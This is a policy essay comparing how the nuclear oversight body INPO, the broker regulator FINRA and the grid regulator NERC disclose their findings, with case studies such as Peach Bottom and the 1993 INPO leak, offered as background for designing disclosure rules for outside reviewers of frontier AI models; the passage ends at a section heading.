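# Confidential or public: how industry oversight bodies disclose what they find, and what rule would suit an AI reviewer

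## What an industry reviewer finds and who can be told

Several American industries pay for oversight bodies that inspect or discipline their member firms. Some of these bodies have legal power over their members and some have none, but each needs a disclosure rule, which sets who learns of a finding, in what detail and when. A finding is a conclusion about a firm recorded by a reviewer, which may be an industry body, a hired auditor or a government institute.

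Three US oversight bodies differ in how they disclose their findings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its evaluations of nuclear plants confidential. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) publishes brokers' disciplinary records by name. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) publishes some violations of power-grid rules and withholds others for security reasons.

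The AI industry now faces the same choice. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists Google, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who want a FINRA-style body for the most advanced models. Six AI companies have also pledged to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

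### The three bodies

Electric utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Its teams visit each US nuclear plant about every two years to compare the plant's operation with standards that INPO writes with the industry. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. No government agency supervises INPO in the ordinary sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the plants, and the only part of INPO's work it checks each year is the accreditation of training programs.

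FINRA examines brokerage firms, more than 3,300 of them in 2022, and enforces its own rules and federal securities law. Any broker or dealer that does business with the public must belong to FINRA, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves or rejects FINRA's rules, inspects its programs and reviews some of its examinations of firms.

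NERC writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. With six regional organizations, it uses audits, spot checks and investigations to check that power companies follow them. Congress gave the standards legal force after the 2003 blackout, and a penalty can exceed $1 million per day for each violation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve every standard. FERC explains that NERC must also submit any monetary penalty to the agency before the penalty takes effect.

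### Three kinds of finding

Reviewers use the word "finding" for quite different conclusions, so a disclosure rule that treats them all alike will suit some badly.

A firm can fall short of best practice without breaking any rule, and INPO deals mainly with shortfalls of this kind. Its executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that when reviewers see a large enough gap, they write an "area for improvement" that records the gap and its causes, then work with the plant to close it. INPO measures plants against a standard higher than law or regulation demands. In its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, FINRA similarly lists "effective practices" separately from its findings and tells firms not to read those practices as new requirements.

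Publishing a shortfall can mislead readers outside the industry, who see a list of faults and cannot easily tell that the plant met every legal requirement. Where members help to write the standard, as they do at INPO, they also have a reason to ask for a lower one if every published shortfall hurts a member's reputation.

A violation is a finding that a firm broke a binding rule. The firm could have known the rule beforehand, and it can usually contest the finding. A power company, for instance, may ask FERC to review a penalty before it takes effect. Both features make publication easier to defend. They also raise the question, which rarely comes up with shortfalls, of whether to publish an accusation or wait for the settled result. Even INPO handles violations differently from its other findings. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), INPO accepts an obligation to ensure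 the NRC learns of any failure to comply with federal regulations that the utility has not already reported.

A reviewer may also find hazards that are nobody's fault. In February 1990 NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of low-pressure relief valve that had caused problems at three plants. If its nozzle was set wrongly, the valve could leak or discharge and disable the safety system it was attached to. This mattered to every plant with the same valve, including plants that had done nothing wrong. While the NRC staff were still drafting their notice, INPO sent the industry its own report, and the staff dropped the notice as a duplicate. INPO does not publish its reports, so the public got no warning.

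GAO counted about 12 such cases over two years, when the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year. The public still had much of the factual record, because plants had to report events to the NRC and anyone could read those reports. Outsiders lacked the judgment that a problem at one plant might also exist at others.

For a hazard, the drafter mostly needs to ask who can act on the warning, and the name of the plant where the problem surfaced matters less. But a precise warning may also help someone who wants to cause harm, which is seldom true of a finding about a gap in a firm's training program. A finding that an AI model could materially help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon will often count as a hazard, because the developer may have broken no rule in building the model.

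One incident can produce several kinds of findings. In June 1989, poor drainage caused an electrical ground fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear it put a jumper cable in the wrong place, two pumps lost power, and the operator shut down the reactor. NRC staff blamed a lack of preventive maintenance and inadequate training. The training gap is a conclusion about Brunswick, while the way the fault developed is a warning to other plants. If an inspector had also concluded that the crew broke a binding procedure, that finding would have been a violation. Attaching a disclosure rule to each finding is therefore safer than attaching one to the whole incident.

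### Who can be told

The possible audiences, from narrowest to widest, differ in what they can do with a finding:

1. The firm's managers can fix the problem. INPO sends plant leaders a summary of their performance twice a quarter.
2. The firm's board can overrule or replace the managers. INPO may turn to it when a utility's management, up to the chief executive, does not respond.
3. Peer firms can look for the same problem in their own operations, which is the purpose of the event reports that INPO circulates.
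4. Insurers can raise the price of cover or refuse it. INPO's evaluation results affect its members' insurance rates.
5. The government regulator can order a change or impose a penalty.
6. The public includes customers, investors, neighbors, journalists and legislators. It also includes competitors and would-be attackers.

The order is only rough, and a rule can skip a step. INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, yet it regards their plant-specific details as unsuitable for general sharing. A rule can also limit what an audience does with a finding. Under the NRC's 1990 procedures, its inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations but could not take copies or base regulatory action on the evaluations.

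Limits on who can see a report do not always hold. NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO report in their possession if the Freedom of Information Act or another law required it, regardless of any agreement between NRC and INPO. Anyone drafting a rule that lets the regulator see a reviewer's findings should check which public-records laws would then apply to those findings.

### Four settings between confidential and public

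"Confidential" and "public" are the two ends of a range. A disclosure rule has four settings, which the drafter can adjust separately.

| Setting | What it decides | Most closed | Most open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who receives the finding | The firm's managers | Everyone |
| Detail | How much they receive | The bare fact of a review | The full report and its evidence |
| Naming | Whether they learn whom it concerns | Industry-wide totals only | The firm and the individuals involved |
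| Timing | When they receive it | Never | As soon as the reviewer records it |

GAO took a middle position on how much detail to publish about the SEC's supervision of FINRA. In July 2024 it issued a sensitive report, and in November it published a version without the material that the SEC considered sensitive. The public version states that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programs in three fiscal years and lists the broad subjects they covered, but it omits the specific findings. A supervisor's findings about an oversight body may therefore be confidential even when that body is known for public disclosure.

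An organization may attach names to some findings and not to others. FINRA names those it disciplines in its disciplinary records, but its annual oversight report arranges findings by topic so that firms can check their own procedures. INPO also discloses some results. Place told Gallier that slightly under 70 percent of the plants INPO deals with were in the category that needs the least attention from it, but he did not name the others. INPO's account of its own methods is public because the NRC included it in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), prepared for an international review of nuclear safety.

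Leaving out a firm's name protects it only if the finding could apply to enough other firms. A finding about an unnamed brokerage could concern any of more than 3,300 firms. But INPO has only 22 members, so a description of the reactor or the date of a shutdown might be enough to identify the plant. In a small industry, a drafter who wants to hide the firm must usually leave out identifying details as well as the name.

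A delay in disclosure may be a brief courtesy or a substantial protection. GAO planned to hold back its 1991 study of INPO for 30 days, unless the members of Congress who had requested it announced the contents sooner. A longer delay can give a firm time to repair a fault before outsiders hear of it, but it leaves those outsiders exposed to the fault in the meantime.

### The arguments from candor and accountability

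The case for secrecy is that it makes a firm and its staff more willing to tell a reviewer about problems the reviewer might otherwise miss. A reviewer spends limited time at a plant, and the people who work there know things that no document records. They will share what they know to get help, but not if doing so might lead to a headline or a lawsuit. INPO holds that plant staff will speak frankly only if they are assured that it will use the information privately and constructively.

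Publicity might also change what a firm tries to achieve. INPO officials told GAO that a utility under public scrutiny would turn defensive and might aim to meet the legal requirements instead of exceeding them. They also expected voluntary cooperation to fall, which matters a good deal to INPO because its members belong by choice, as Camacho (2026) points out in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. On this view, publication harms the people it should protect, because the reviewer learns less and the firm aims lower.

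The main argument for publicity is that people who bear the risk can act only on findings they have seen. An investor who learns that a broker is dishonest can move their money, and a town that learns a utility's plant is faulty can press for repairs. Publicity also deters violations, because a firm that expects customers and investors to hear of one has a reason to prevent it beyond any fine the reviewer can impose. This may matter most where fines are small relative to the firm's revenue.

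Disclosing findings also makes the reviewer accountable. Chief executives of the utilities that INPO evaluates sit on its board, and Thomas lists capture by the industry among the main criticisms of self-regulatory bodies, even those under government supervision. An outsider who hears only that a firm passed its review cannot tell whether the firm is sound or the reviewer lenient. Outsiders who can read the findings can compare them with what later went wrong and ask why the reviewer missed a problem or understated it.

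## Keeping evaluations confidential: the nuclear industry's INPO

INPO depends on confidentiality more than FINRA or NERC does. Plant staff speak to its evaluators in private, its president delivers its harshest judgments to chief executives in person, and the public sees neither the report nor the rating. But a scandal at a Pennsylvania plant in the 1980s and a leak in 1993 made some of INPO's papers public, so outsiders can compare what INPO told its members with what the government and the public knew at the time.

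### From the visit to the boardroom

An evaluation starts with a visit of about two weeks. INPO supplies part of the team and other utilities lend experienced staff as peer evaluators, according to Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, in the talk *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. The evaluators watch people work, question them and compare what they find with INPO's written performance objectives. At the Peach Bottom plant in 1985, for example, one objective was that managers monitor and assess the station's activities. The evaluator found that managers and supervisors did too little day-to-day coaching, and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance more often.

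The team then presents its results to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. Before the Peach Bottom meeting in January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's chief executive extracts from the preliminary findings and asked to discuss the overall assessment privately afterward. The utility later gave these papers to the NRC with a cover letter from its own president, Austin (1988).

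INPO's written report sets out specific findings with examples and recommendations, but INPO leaves some of its judgments out. After an evaluation in December 1984, it gave Peach Bottom's executives a separate note with six subjective comments, explaining that it did not put such comments in the report. One of them described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor performance.

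INPO also rated each plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the lowest category. Chief executives learn one another's results. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them each utility's latest rating, by name. INPO kept the ratings from the public but shared them with the people whose opinion a utility's chief executive probably valued most.

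INPO returns sooner to a plant that does poorly. After the 1984 evaluation, it scheduled Peach Bottom's next one early, then sent a small team for a "progress check" and wrote to the chief executive about what the team saw. If the executives do not respond, INPO can go to the board. Wallace says INPO's pressure can lead a company to change its leadership or even shut down a plant.

The two-year interval between evaluations is longer than the roughly 17 months GAO reported in 1991, but INPO also monitors plants' operating data continuously, according to Camacho.

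### Who receives the report

INPO vice president Kindley (1994) told the NRC that INPO gives an evaluation report only to the utility that runs the plant. The utility can have INPO send the report to others, and its insurer may require this. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers its members for plant damage and the cost of buying replacement power during an outage, asked Peach Bottom's owner to share its reports as a condition of insurance. In November 1984, the owner instructed INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors.

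A rating affects both the premium and the coverage, according to Wallace, who gives no amounts. INPO can therefore cost a utility money without a fine or an announcement. NEIL, which insured utilities' own losses, could take a bad evaluation into account. But GAO found in 1991 that the insurers covering the industry's liability for harm to others did not receive the reports, so they could not consider them.

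### What the regulator sees

In August 1990 the NRC tightened its rules for reading INPO's reports after a complaint from Congress. A House subcommittee had objected in April that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant's safety. The NRC had first replied that it did not need to see every report, because utilities already had to disclose significant violations and safety deficiencies.

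The new procedures required the inspectors stationed at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, record each reading, compare INPO's results with the NRC's own, and check that the utility had reported any significant safety issue. Inspectors could not base regulatory action on an evaluation, but if they saw an urgent safety question in one and a senior official agreed, they could ask the utility what it was doing about it. NRC staff could not name a case in which an evaluation had led to such a follow-up. They told GAO that inspectors usually already knew of serious problems.

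Because inspectors could not take copies, the evaluations also stayed out of NRC files, where a public-records request might have reached them.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991, though the NRC had done so to some extent before. In 1982 it cut one kind of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

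A larger shift of this sort may be under way. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's own safety culture in defending a plan to inspect plants less often. The two bodies work together publicly as well, and the title page of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) lists INPO as joint preparer. If the NRC inspects less and relies on INPO more, private evaluations will replace some of the public record.

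The NRC, the government regulator, publishes a rating of each reactor. In March 2026 it listed five reactors, at Hope Creek, South Texas, V.C. Summer and Watts Bar, in the second of its five performance categories and none in the lower three. Every other reactor it rated was in the top category. INPO's top category holds a smaller share of plants. The two scales measure different things, but INPO's evidently distinguishes among plants that the NRC rates the same.

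### Warnings that the public did not get

Under an agreement revised in October 1988, the NRC would make "reasonable efforts" to check INPO's private event reports before issuing a public notice on the same event. This is why NRC staff dropped the notice about relief valves in 1990.

In this way, the NRC dropped about one in sixteen of the notices it would otherwise have issued. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already covered the subject.

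That would not have required INPO to publish any plant evaluations. The NRC also sometimes decided not to issue a notice when a reactor manufacturer had already warned its customers, but it made the manufacturer's report public. A disclosure rule can likewise make hazard warnings public while keeping each plant's evaluation confidential.

### The leak of 1993

In December 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen compared 56 leaked INPO documents with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas INPO evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The group said the NRC had noted fewer than half of INPO's findings, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. On training and qualification, INPO had cited 35 problems and the NRC had addressed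 13.

In INPO's reply to the NRC, Kindley wrote that the reports were copyrighted and private, and that someone had obtained them surreptitiously. INPO allowed the NRC to paraphrase two of them to answer questions from two senators.

The NRC (1994) defended the differences to Senator Joseph Lieberman. It said that an INPO report recorded the details of one intensive visit, while NRC assessments summarized 12 to 24 months of inspections. INPO also measured plants against standards that NRC rules did not impose.

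The NRC (1994) checked the comparison finding by finding for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where INPO had made five findings in January 1993. Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had ignored three of them and contradicted two. The NRC agreed that the group had reported INPO's findings accurately, but judged its own overall assessment and INPO's to be in "substantial agreement".

Some of the gaps were indeed small. INPO had found that the plant could not be sure how accurately it measured workers' radiation doses, a problem the NRC had missed. Two of almost 200 test measurements had errors above the recommended limit, exceeding it by at most 8 percent, and the recorded doses were far below the legal maximum.

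Another gap, over teamwork, looks more serious. INPO had found that poor teamwork and communication hampered operators during simulated emergencies. Three months later, operators accidentally sent about 13,570 gallons of reactor cooling water into a storage tank, and NRC inspectors listed communications among the weaknesses they saw. The NRC described the accident in its summary assessment but did not highlight teamwork, because it did not consider teamwork a major weakness over the whole period.

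The NRC was judging its own work here, so its finding of agreement deserves some caution. Its review did find that a supervisor had not read INPO's report on Davis-Besse, although the rules required it, and the NRC found similar lapses at other sites.

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how INPO's private pressure worked on a utility that resisted it. Most of the record comes from a 12-page letter Pate wrote to a committee of the utility's board on January 11, 1988, so it gives INPO's side.

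After the December 1984 evaluation, INPO told the utility's top two executives that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled a control rod, Pate met privately with the same two executives. That autumn the rating improved to 4.

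The regulator knew about the plant's problems. The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. In June 1986 it criticized the plant's management in a formal assessment, and in November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive. By then, both public and private criticism had failed to fix the plant's problems.

The worst facts came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO or the NRC's inspectors. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers in late 1986 to sit with the operating shifts and make them more professional. They reported the operators' conduct to management and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. It acted after its investigators had begun to confirm the information, according to *Proposed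 Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988).

Pate's chronology mentions problems with operators' attitudes before the shutdown, but no reports of sleeping. INPO heard in May 1987 that almost every control-room operator had allegedly been asleep or inattentive at some time. In December, INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation, but the company refused until Pate insisted. An INPO manager found about seven inches of interview records, including one account that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

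By then INPO had turned to the board. Pate warned the board's committee in August 1987 that the company's basic approach had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. The next month INPO again gave the plant a 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was raising these problems when the company had just reorganized.

In the January letter, Pate called the operators' behavior an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, but placed overall responsibility on the company's head office. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at the head office appeared to have been held to account. He asked for copies to go to all the directors, NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior managers. Joseph Rhodes of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) later wrote that INPO had requested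 public disclosure, but the letter does not request it.

The letter probably became public through the NRC. Austin sent it there on January 29, with the plant's docket numbers, and said it raised "no new substantive issues". A newsletter had quoted it by February 22, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by TMI-Alert, a group critical of the utility. One NRC copy carries the stamp of a freedom-of-information request, but the request number suggests 1989, which is too late to explain the first release.

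Austin resigned on February 3, and the chief executive, James Everett, retired in April. TMI-Alert attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. In August the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, which it said was its largest penalty ever for a utility (NRC 1988).

The executives stayed through three years of private warnings and left within three months of the letter. That timing suggests publicity mattered, but the company also faced other pressures. TMI-Alert puts the cost of replacement electricity at $5 million a month. The directors had set up a committee on nuclear oversight, and the company was already looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear division. The company did not give the NRC a comprehensive response to the shutdown until April 1988, after what the NRC described as considerable prodding from the agency and other outside organizations.

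Secrecy let INPO tell directors bluntly that their chief executive's organization was at fault. But for two years, state officials and Peach Bottom's neighbors did not know that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category. They could have read the NRC's criticism during that time, so secrecy hid INPO's judgment more than the existence of problems. This one case cannot show how often private pressure fails, because a utility that quietly heeds a warning leaves much less of a public record.

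### INPO's four reasons for secrecy

INPO officials gave GAO four reasons for keeping evaluations from the public.

Their first argument was that the reports list shortfalls from a standard of excellence, so publishing them would be counterproductive. The 1993 leak gives this some support. The small dosimetry error at Davis-Besse became part of a comparison that Public Citizen's project director said showed "an industry in decline". Still, a reviewer can reduce such misunderstanding by explaining its standard or publishing only serious findings. The NRC publishes a performance category for every reactor, with a short account of what each category means. The risk of misreading is a much stronger reason to withhold minor findings than to withhold a rating of 5.

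The officials also argued that publicity would make utilities and their staff less candid. GAO recorded this claim without testing it. When GAO asked NRC staff about it, they referred to INPO's position and a recent court decision. At Peach Bottom the company withheld its own investigation from INPO even though INPO kept its evaluations private, so a promise of secrecy does not guarantee candor from management. Studies of reporting systems in other industries offer better evidence on the candor of individual staff.

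The third reason was that a utility under public scrutiny would turn defensive and aim only to meet the rules. Pate complained that Philadelphia Electric was defensive, and the NRC found that it focused on compliance instead of the root causes of its problems. The NRC was criticizing the plant at the same time, so it is unclear whether public scrutiny caused this attitude, but keeping INPO's criticism private was not enough to prevent it.

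Finally, INPO feared that publication would turn it from an adviser into a regulator. If anyone could read its findings, the NRC would face pressure to act on each one, and plant staff might treat evaluators as inspectors. Companies might also decline to join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers.

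Yet INPO already does more than advise. Its ratings affect insurance, and a former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The argument for treating INPO's conclusions as private advice weakens as the government relies on them more.

### What the law protects

INPO can control its own copies of a report, but the Freedom of Information Act applies to any copy the government holds. The act lets anyone obtain an agency's records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

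In 1984 Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's reports on plant events, which are separate from its plant evaluations. INPO had given the event reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not pass them on. The NRC refused a request for such reports, arguing that releasing them would make it harder for the government to get necessary information from INPO.

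Under a 1974 decision, *National Parks*, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. In 1987 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington doubted that the NRC had met this test. The NRC could legally compel its licensees to hand over the reports, so it would not lose the information if INPO stopped volunteering them. The agency would have to show that compelled reports were likely to be worse than voluntary ones.

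A second panel took up that question in 1991 and asked for testimony from "working-level employees" about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO's analysts. This would have tested the candor argument, but the full court set the panel's decision aside before anyone could testify.

In 1992 the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Buckley (1992) wrote for the majority in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The agency has to prove the custom but not harm in each case, so nobody had to ask plant workers whether disclosure would make them say less. The majority considered it "a matter of common sense" that people would stop cooperating if the government broke their confidence.

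Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. She objected that a company could now make a category of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough, and no judge would review whether the practice was reasonable. She cited a case about silicone breast implants, in which a court had ordered the release of animal tests and complaint surveys that a company had voluntarily given the government. Those documents reflected badly on the product, so a company would not customarily publish them. She also thought that INPO's reports would help the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job.

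Critical Mass also objected that agencies and firms could hide a submission by agreeing to call it voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had dropped plans for wider mandatory reporting once INPO offered a voluntary system. Buckley answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

The 1992 ruling left the older test in place for information the government compels. If the NRC had required the event reports, it could have withheld them only by showing that release would make them less reliable, harm the supplier's competitive position or damage another interest the exemption protects. Competitive harm would probably have been hard to prove for utilities, which then had few competitors.

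The Supreme Court removed the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information can lose its protection when the government gives no such assurance.

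If the NRC compelled INPO to hand over its reports today, they would therefore not automatically become public. INPO already keeps them private, and a promise from the NRC to do the same would probably be enough to justify withholding them. If the NRC instead announced beforehand that it would publish what it collected, INPO's claim to confidentiality would be much weaker. Congress could also require publication by statute. Since 2016, an agency that relies on an exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release.

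The exemption does not bind state governments, which have their own powers. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on their recent investigations of Peach Bottom. The utility appealed the following month.

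## Publishing disciplinary records by name: FINRA

FINRA publishes much more than INPO does, but it examines and investigates brokerage firms in confidence and names them only when it files a complaint or settles a case. So when staff decide that a problem needs formal action, they are usually also deciding to make it public.

FINRA can publish disciplinary records by name partly because it has legal powers that INPO lacks, so it depends less on people choosing to talk. Under its Rule 8210, firms and their staff must hand over documents and testify under oath, and anyone who refuses may face a fine, a suspension or a bar from the industry.

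### From examination to appeal

| Stage | Who learns of the problem | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Examination or market surveillance | FINRA and the firm | Common findings by topic, without firms' names |
| Cautionary Action (an informal warning) | FINRA and the recipient | Nothing |
| Investigation | FINRA, the firm and sometimes other regulators | Nothing |
| Notice that staff intend to recommend charges | The firm or broker concerned | Sometimes an entry on an individual broker's record |
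| Small fine under the minor-violation plan | FINRA and the recipient | Nothing in the disciplinary database |
| Settlement | Everyone | The settlement, with names |
| Complaint | Everyone | The accusation, with names |
| Decision and appeal | Everyone | The decision, any appeal to the SEC and the later opinions |

When FINRA's examiners or surveillance systems find a problem, the firm is usually the first to hear of it. Under its Rapid Remediation program, FINRA tells a firm about certain potential problems so that the firm can fix them without an enforcement case, according to FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026). FINRA also sends firms "report cards" based on its market surveillance. Other firms learn of common problems from FINRA's annual oversight report, which serves much the same purpose as INPO's event reports but is public.

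If a violation is minor and has harmed neither customers nor the market, staff may stop at Cautionary Action, which is a warning letter. FINRA's *Enforcement* explains that this is not formal discipline and does not go into the Central Registration Depository, the industry's database of registration records. Staff do consider it in any later case, so a firm can build up a history of warnings that its customers never see. FINRA's lawyers now contact the firm or broker before issuing the letter, to give them a chance to dispute its conclusions.

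Investigations are confidential too, with exceptions. FINRA tells firms in *Regulatory Notice 09-17* that it may share what it learns with the SEC and other agencies, hand it over in response to a subpoena or use it in a disciplinary case.

When staff decide to recommend formal charges, they call the firm or broker, describe the charges and the main evidence, and confirm the call in a letter. The letter is called a Wells notice, named after the chairman of a 1972 committee on SEC enforcement. The recipient now has 30 days to argue against the charges.

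A firm can often keep a Wells notice private, although a publicly traded company may have to tell its investors. An individual broker has to report the notice on Form U4, the broker's registration form. FINRA's public BrokerCheck database draws on that form, so the broker's name may become public before FINRA has charged anyone. A drafter who wants to keep accusations private until the reviewer has tested them should check whether other disclosure rules could make them public sooner, especially rules that expose staff more than the firm.

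Most cases end in a settlement, which FINRA calls a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent. If the two sides cannot agree, FINRA files a complaint. Before either a settlement or a complaint, an office that took no part in the investigation must check the charges and the evidence.

A hearing officer employed by FINRA and two panelists from the industry decide a contested case. The respondent can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA publishes the hearing decision without waiting for these appeals, but it must state that the findings and sanctions are open to review. If a case goes to the SEC, FINRA must also announce the appeal and say whether the sanction is on hold.

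### Rule 8313: complaints and decisions

Rule 8313 requires FINRA to release a copy of every disciplinary complaint and decision, normally with names. The rule counts settlements as decisions. It excludes letters that impose small fines under the minor-violation plan (SEC, *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2013).

Under the same rule, FINRA also publishes emergency orders to stop harmful conduct, suspensions for unpaid fines, and certain decisions on whether a person or firm disqualified by law from the industry may stay in it. It used to remove names from the disqualification decisions, but now includes them so that investors know whom they are dealing with.

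FINRA treats appeals over membership applications differently, normally removing identifying details. Applicants have to disclose business plans and commercial agreements, and FINRA often turns firms down for lacking capacity rather than for wrongdoing. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-27* concludes that naming these firms would do more harm than good. This is close to INPO's argument about shortfalls, though FINRA applies it to a much narrower set of documents.

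FINRA may remove from any document confidential customer information and details that raise serious concerns about privacy, safety or identity theft, unless investor protection outweighs those concerns. It may also withhold a whole document in "extraordinary circumstances" where publication would be fundamentally unfair.

A law firm found the wording of the second power vague and suggested that FINRA should at least publish the type of document, its date and the reason for withholding it. A group of investors' lawyers opposed the power altogether, arguing that withholding records would weaken deterrence. FINRA kept its discretion, saying that it needed to be able to respond to truly unique cases. The law firm's suggestion would still be easy to add to a disclosure rule, and it would let outsiders count the withheld records without seeing their contents.

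FINRA's online database goes back to 2005, so a customer can still find a case from two decades ago. FINRA supplies older decisions on request.

### Removing the publicity thresholds in 2013

Until December 16, 2013, FINRA named the respondent in a formal disciplinary case if the decision imposed a suspension, an expulsion, a bar or a penalty of at least $10,000, or if the case involved a rule on a designated list. It publicized only complaints that alleged a violation of a listed rule. FINRA could publish other decisions without names, and its chief executive could order the release of a case that raised an important policy question. Anyone who already knew of a particular complaint or decision could ask for a copy.

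The 2013 amendments removed these thresholds. FINRA argued that detailed records would deter misconduct, help investors choose a broker and show other firms which practices to avoid. People facing charges could also look up how FINRA had treated similar cases.

FINRA also wanted to remove an inconsistency. The thresholds kept some cases out of the disciplinary database even though BrokerCheck already contained summaries of them, and the SEC published its own enforcement cases regardless of the size of the sanction. A threshold does little to protect a firm if the same facts are public elsewhere.

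Critics objected mainly to publishing complaints, which contain accusations FINRA has yet to prove. Sylvia Scott, a lawyer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Finra proposes wider release of complaints* (2013), warned that customers' lawyers would introduce the full complaint in arbitration, where it could prejudice the case against the broker. Another lawyer pointed out that FINRA brings far more cases than the SEC. The Financial Services Institute, a trade group, asked FINRA not to post complaints that it had withdrawn or that a panel had dismissed.

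FINRA offered several safeguards in reply. Each published complaint comes with a statement that FINRA has made no findings on the allegations. If a complaint is dismissed or withdrawn, FINRA posts the order alongside the original complaint. FINRA also promised to continue limiting press releases about complaints to cases with an important policy or investor-protection reason.

These measures help someone who reads the complaint in FINRA's database. They do less to address Scott's worry, because FINRA displays the warning on the database, not on each document. A lawyer could download a complaint and use it without the warning. FINRA could largely fix this by printing the complaint's status on every page.

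FINRA also defended posting dismissed and withdrawn complaints by arguing that BrokerCheck kept them, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 8313* (2013). That argument is now weaker for withdrawn complaints than for dismissed ones, because the current BrokerCheck rule excludes proceedings withdrawn by the authority that brought them.

The SEC approved the change in June 2013. The critics InvestmentNews quoted gave no figures on how many brokers had lost work or customers over a failed complaint, so the harm to innocent brokers is plausible but unmeasured. FINRA also did not measure the extra deterrence it expected.

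FINRA applied the new version of Rule 8313 to pending cases, except for settlements that respondents had already signed. Those respondents had agreed to publication under the old version, which continued to govern their cases.

### Rule 8312: BrokerCheck

BrokerCheck covers both firms and individual brokers. Under Rule 8312, its information comes mainly from the registration forms that brokers, firms and regulators file. A broker's entry may list customer complaints, arbitration awards and criminal matters as well as regulatory sanctions. Many of these items are not findings by FINRA, and they include some customer complaints more than two years old that nobody has settled or adjudicated.

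The rule also keeps some information private:

- BrokerCheck shows which qualification exams a broker has passed, but not the scores or the failures.
- It omits home addresses, Social Security numbers and information meant only for regulators.
- It leaves out two items from the form a firm files when a broker departs: the stated reason for leaving and any report of an internal review.
- Other events on that form appear after three business days, or sooner if the broker's own registration form reports the same event.

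A broker can add a comment to the entry, which FINRA publishes with it.

A full entry stays public while a broker is registered and for ten years afterward. FINRA then removes the entries of most former brokers but keeps those of anyone who was ever the subject of a final regulatory action. It also keeps entries for former brokers registered at any time since August 1999 who have a criminal conviction, were subject to certain court rulings about investments, or lost an arbitration or lawsuit over their sales practices. FINRA sets no end date for these remaining entries, which show the event, the person's employment history and the exams they passed.

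FINRA last amended the BrokerCheck rule in June 2024. The enforcement changes it has announced since 2025 mostly affect what happens before a case becomes public and do not change the scope of either publicity rule.

### What employers and customers do with the records

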